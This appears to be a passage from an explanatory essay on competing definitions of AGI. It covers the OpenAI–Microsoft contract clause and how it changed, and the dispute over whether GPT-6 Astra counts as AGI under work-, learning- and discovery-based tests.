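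If a forecast doesn't define AGI, there is no way to settle whether it came true. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of nine predictions with just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out the missing definition in a Korean article, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"). The report grades its predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. "AGI 2027" had already come true by Greg Brockman's personal standard before Benaich published it, but most experts would expect it to fail by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

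| Source | What has to happen | Latest forecast | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 survey |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 survey |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | Median September 2027 | Second half of 2026 |
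| Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | Median April 2030 | December 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 | June 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all human researchers at an AI company | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
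| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

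## How companies and contracts have used the definition

From 2019 until April 2026, AGI was a term in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and billions of dollars could depend on whether AGI had been achieved. Companies also use the term, or a substitute, to tell staff, investors and the public what they are trying to build, and different companies stress different abilities.

### What the companies want to build

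OpenAI has publicly defined AGI in two ways, in terms of work in its charter and in terms of intelligence elsewhere, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used a version of the second definition. In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson objected to the wording of that definition, asking which humans OpenAI meant, what the machines had to be smarter at, and what tools or memory they could use.

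Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition of AGI as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". OpenAI's charter does not limit the work to cognitive tasks, and it requires machines to outperform people, so a machine could meet Fortune's definition years before it met the charter's.

Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone pays for them. This definition emphasizes breadth. Demis Hassabis, the company's head, has a stricter standard. He says current systems fall short of AGI partly because they are inconsistent and lack real originality.

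Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he finds imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can prove unsolved theorems, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies. Because this definition compares the model with the best humans and emphasizes science, it comes closest to a discovery-based definition. The new name avoids some old arguments, but someone still has to decide which fields are relevant and how to tell whether a model is smarter than a laureate.

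In a podcast interview in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real benchmark. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, made its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay under human control and often specialise in a field such as medicine.

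Nadella's standard is much stricter than the charter's. Microsoft had a financial reason to want a strict one, because it stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI reached AGI.

### What AGI would have triggered

In 2019, Microsoft supplied the money OpenAI needed for computing. That July, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement from that announcement. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI.

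According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

Under these terms, OpenAI stood to benefit from a low threshold for AGI and Microsoft from a high one, and the charter's wording was loose enough to support either. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined an ending in which OpenAI's new chief executive and board hand the investors a cheque for their capped return, say "bye", and go back to running OpenAI for humanity's benefit.

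OpenAI never declared AGI to get out of its contract with Microsoft. A disputed declaration would probably have led to a court fight with the company that supplied much of its money and computing, so the contract's AGI clause was more useful as a threat in negotiations than as a way out.

### The $100 billion test

By 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI, but it did not become public until December 2024. The news site The Information then reported, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion.

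The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the contract kept a version of the charter's test, so the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The profit test is a strange definition of intelligence, but it makes sense as a contract term. Investors whose returns are capped want to reach the cap before their rights run out. The test protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI and gave OpenAI a reason to build whatever sold best. Under this contract, a popular subscription service would have brought AGI much closer than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would have earned little profit.

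Profit also depends on more than what a machine can do. Suppose OpenAI and a rival both built systems that could do most office work. Competition might push prices so low that neither company ever earned $100 billion in profit. OpenAI would then not have AGI under the contract, although the same system would have qualified if the rival had failed. OpenAI would also have trouble reaching the profit threshold if it gave the system away to benefit humanity, as its mission might suggest.

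The profit figure still left room for argument. The reported wording requires systems *able* to generate the profits, which could mean that they qualify before they earn the money. OpenAI might have earned $5 billion in a year and argued that its systems could clearly earn the rest over the next decade, but Microsoft would have disputed that forecast.

### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement, under which OpenAI could still declare AGI but an independent expert panel had to verify it. OpenAI (2025) set out what would follow from the panel's verdict:

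- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service, Azure, would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were due to end after 2030 anyway.

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft therefore had less to lose if OpenAI declared AGI, and OpenAI's declaration would no longer take effect without outside agreement.

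The timing of the verdict was still worth a lot of money. In a made-up example where OpenAI has revenue of $50 billion a year and owes Microsoft a fifth of it, a verdict one year earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion. Microsoft would get some of that back on paper because it owned about 27% of OpenAI, but it would still be more than $7 billion worse off.

This version gave OpenAI a reason to build whatever would persuade the panel. It is hard to know what that was, because OpenAI's announcement named neither the panel's members nor the standard they would use. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not say what it was. If the $100 billion test still applied, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting more than in AI. If the panel had to apply the charter, it would have needed to measure AI's performance across most paid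 work, which nobody has done. Independent experts could make the decision fairer, but the definition would remain unclear unless they wrote one.

### The end of the trigger

The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider.

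The announcement does not expressly abolish the AGI clause. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows Microsoft, both concluded from the announcement's phrase about technology progress that the clause was gone. Greg Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything.

OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early, and Microsoft gave up the chance to keep receiving them for as long as the panel remained unconvinced. AGI was probably not the only reason for the change. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and according to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business.

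The new terms serve the same purpose as the old ones without defining AGI. They depend on the year 2030 and a cap on payments, which an accountant can check, and neither company gains or loses under the deal by calling a model AGI.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era on 3 September 2026, a little over four months later. If the October 2025 terms had still applied, Microsoft would have needed to know immediately whether this was a formal declaration. Instead, Brockman could describe AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and, as Siegler records, a "gray, fuzzy thing". He also suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival.

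OpenAI's leaders used different standards that week. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said the real question was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stored what it learned in its weights or in written notes. His standard is close to a learning-based definition, although Hendrycks and colleagues would not accept learning that is stored in notes.

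Sam Altman told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, measured the claim against OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by work. The test for whether Astra was AGI could therefore be learning, invention or work, depending on which account a reader saw.

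According to Information Age, Altman had also said on a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said it would not matter.

Jensen Huang added his announcement on the Monday after the launch. He had a clear interest, because AI companies buy Nvidia's processors in large numbers. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them, and a customer who believes that spending on this scale has produced AGI has a good reason to spend more.

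### What the launch measured

OpenAI put Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath at the top of its launch page, and called Astra "the world's best computer use model". OpenAI's charter defines AGI by work, but EconoTimes points out in an October 2026 article on Astra's results that the company published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

There is an innocent explanation for this suspicious-looking omission. Several rival models already score around 85% on GDPval's published tasks, so Astra would probably have done well too, and customers would have learned little from another high score. Running Astra on the tasks OpenAI has kept private would have been more informative.

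The launch page also has mixed results for other professional work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored more than 90% on BenchCAD, which tests computer-aided design, and on BrowseComp, which tests searching the web. But on OpenAI's internal tasks, Astra scored 50.0% for design and 40.9% for data science, and it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these figures compares Astra with people, so they cannot show whether it outperforms workers, which the charter requires.

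OpenAI labels Astra's headline figure for computer use, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a "partial score" and says it covers only jobs that do not need the internet. Astra may therefore have fully completed far fewer of the jobs. The same is probably true of the 59.3% OpenAI reports for Agents' Last Exam, since Snorkel AI's leaderboard has Astra fully passing only 34.2% of those tasks.

### The replies

The AGI Society notes that Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to the ten-task test from his bet with Miles Brundage. The test set a definite threshold for judging Huang's claim, but almost no human could reach it.

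Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He described ARC-AGI-3 as a test of one part of AGI, fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. This is a good objection to treating the ARC score as proof of AGI. But "all" is a stricter standard than the charter's "most", and it leaves out paid work, so Walsh and Brockman could both be right by their own definitions.

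Johnson goes further. She thinks AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", because a high score shows only that a system does well on that benchmark, not that it belongs to a fundamentally different category. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, since no definition or measure of it is stable enough to support that judgement. This is a strong reason to reject Brockman's confidence but a weaker reason to conclude that Astra is not AGI, because nobody can show that it falls short either. AGI also need not be a separate category. Morris and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree, in which case benchmark scores can at least be evidence of how far a system has progressed.

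The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over more than 70 years, without choosing a definition. The tests include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and one named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. For some tests, including Turing's, the Society's table has evidence only from earlier GPT models. The Society concluded that Astra's results cover several proposed aspects of general intelligence and that nobody has directly tested Astra on others. On this account, it is fairer to call Brockman's claim mostly untested than to call it false.

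### Verdicts on Astra

One of Astra's own results gets three different verdicts, depending on the family of definition. The table omits the Navier–Stokes proof because a stronger model found it.

| Family | Result | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Work-based | Its work was at least as good as a professional's on 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index | No |
| Learning-based | It needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, with a harness that kept its reasoning | Yes, if small games can stand for all learning |
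| Discovery-based | It helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers | Partly, since it produced new mathematics but with people's help |

The work-based verdict is the firmest of the three, but it also depends on the test. A tester using GDPval instead might well have found that Astra outperformed the professional more often than not. That result still would not fully satisfy the charter, which also counts manual work.

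The claim that the system is AGI is easiest to defend when the test is learning, and OpenAI's launch prominently featured the result that supports it. The claim has the least support under the definition that OpenAI itself adopted in 2018.

### Self-interest or a vague term

Walsh has a cynical explanation for such choices. He agreed with Altman that "AGI" is an irrelevant marketing term, but told Information Age that it is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he said needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was then worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to go public.

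The contract's history partly supports Walsh. The most precise threshold that either OpenAI or Microsoft is known to have accepted was financial. Microsoft's chief executive argued for a very demanding standard while his company could lose rights if AGI arrived, and the head of the leading AI chipmaker said AGI had arrived while his customers were deciding how many more chips to buy.

But self-interest does not fully explain OpenAI's behavior. For almost seven years, declaring AGI could have freed the company from important obligations to Microsoft, but it never did so, although the fear of a lawsuit may have held it back. Brockman made his claim only after it had lost its value under the contract. Marketing also does not easily explain why a chief executive would call the product's main selling point irrelevant.

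The other explanation is that a vague term was bound to cause disputes once machines met some of its meanings and not others. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. This view may be convenient for OpenAI, but people with no shares in the company disagree in the same way. Months before the launch, Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors argued that language models already had general intelligence, and many philosophers rejected their argument. Gubrud and Goertzel also meant different things by the term long before anyone could make money from it. The critics of September 2026 used different standards too, and Marcus has a bet that he will win if AI fails to meet his standard.

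Vagueness therefore better explains why the dispute exists, while self-interest helps explain which results a company puts at the top of its launch page. Their effects are hard to separate after the fact, because a company with many definitions to choose from can always find one that its newest model meets. Separating them would be easier if a company named its test and threshold before it had the results. For its next model, OpenAI could publish in advance what score on private GDPval tasks it would accept as meeting the charter's definition for the occupations covered, and what score it would accept as falling short.
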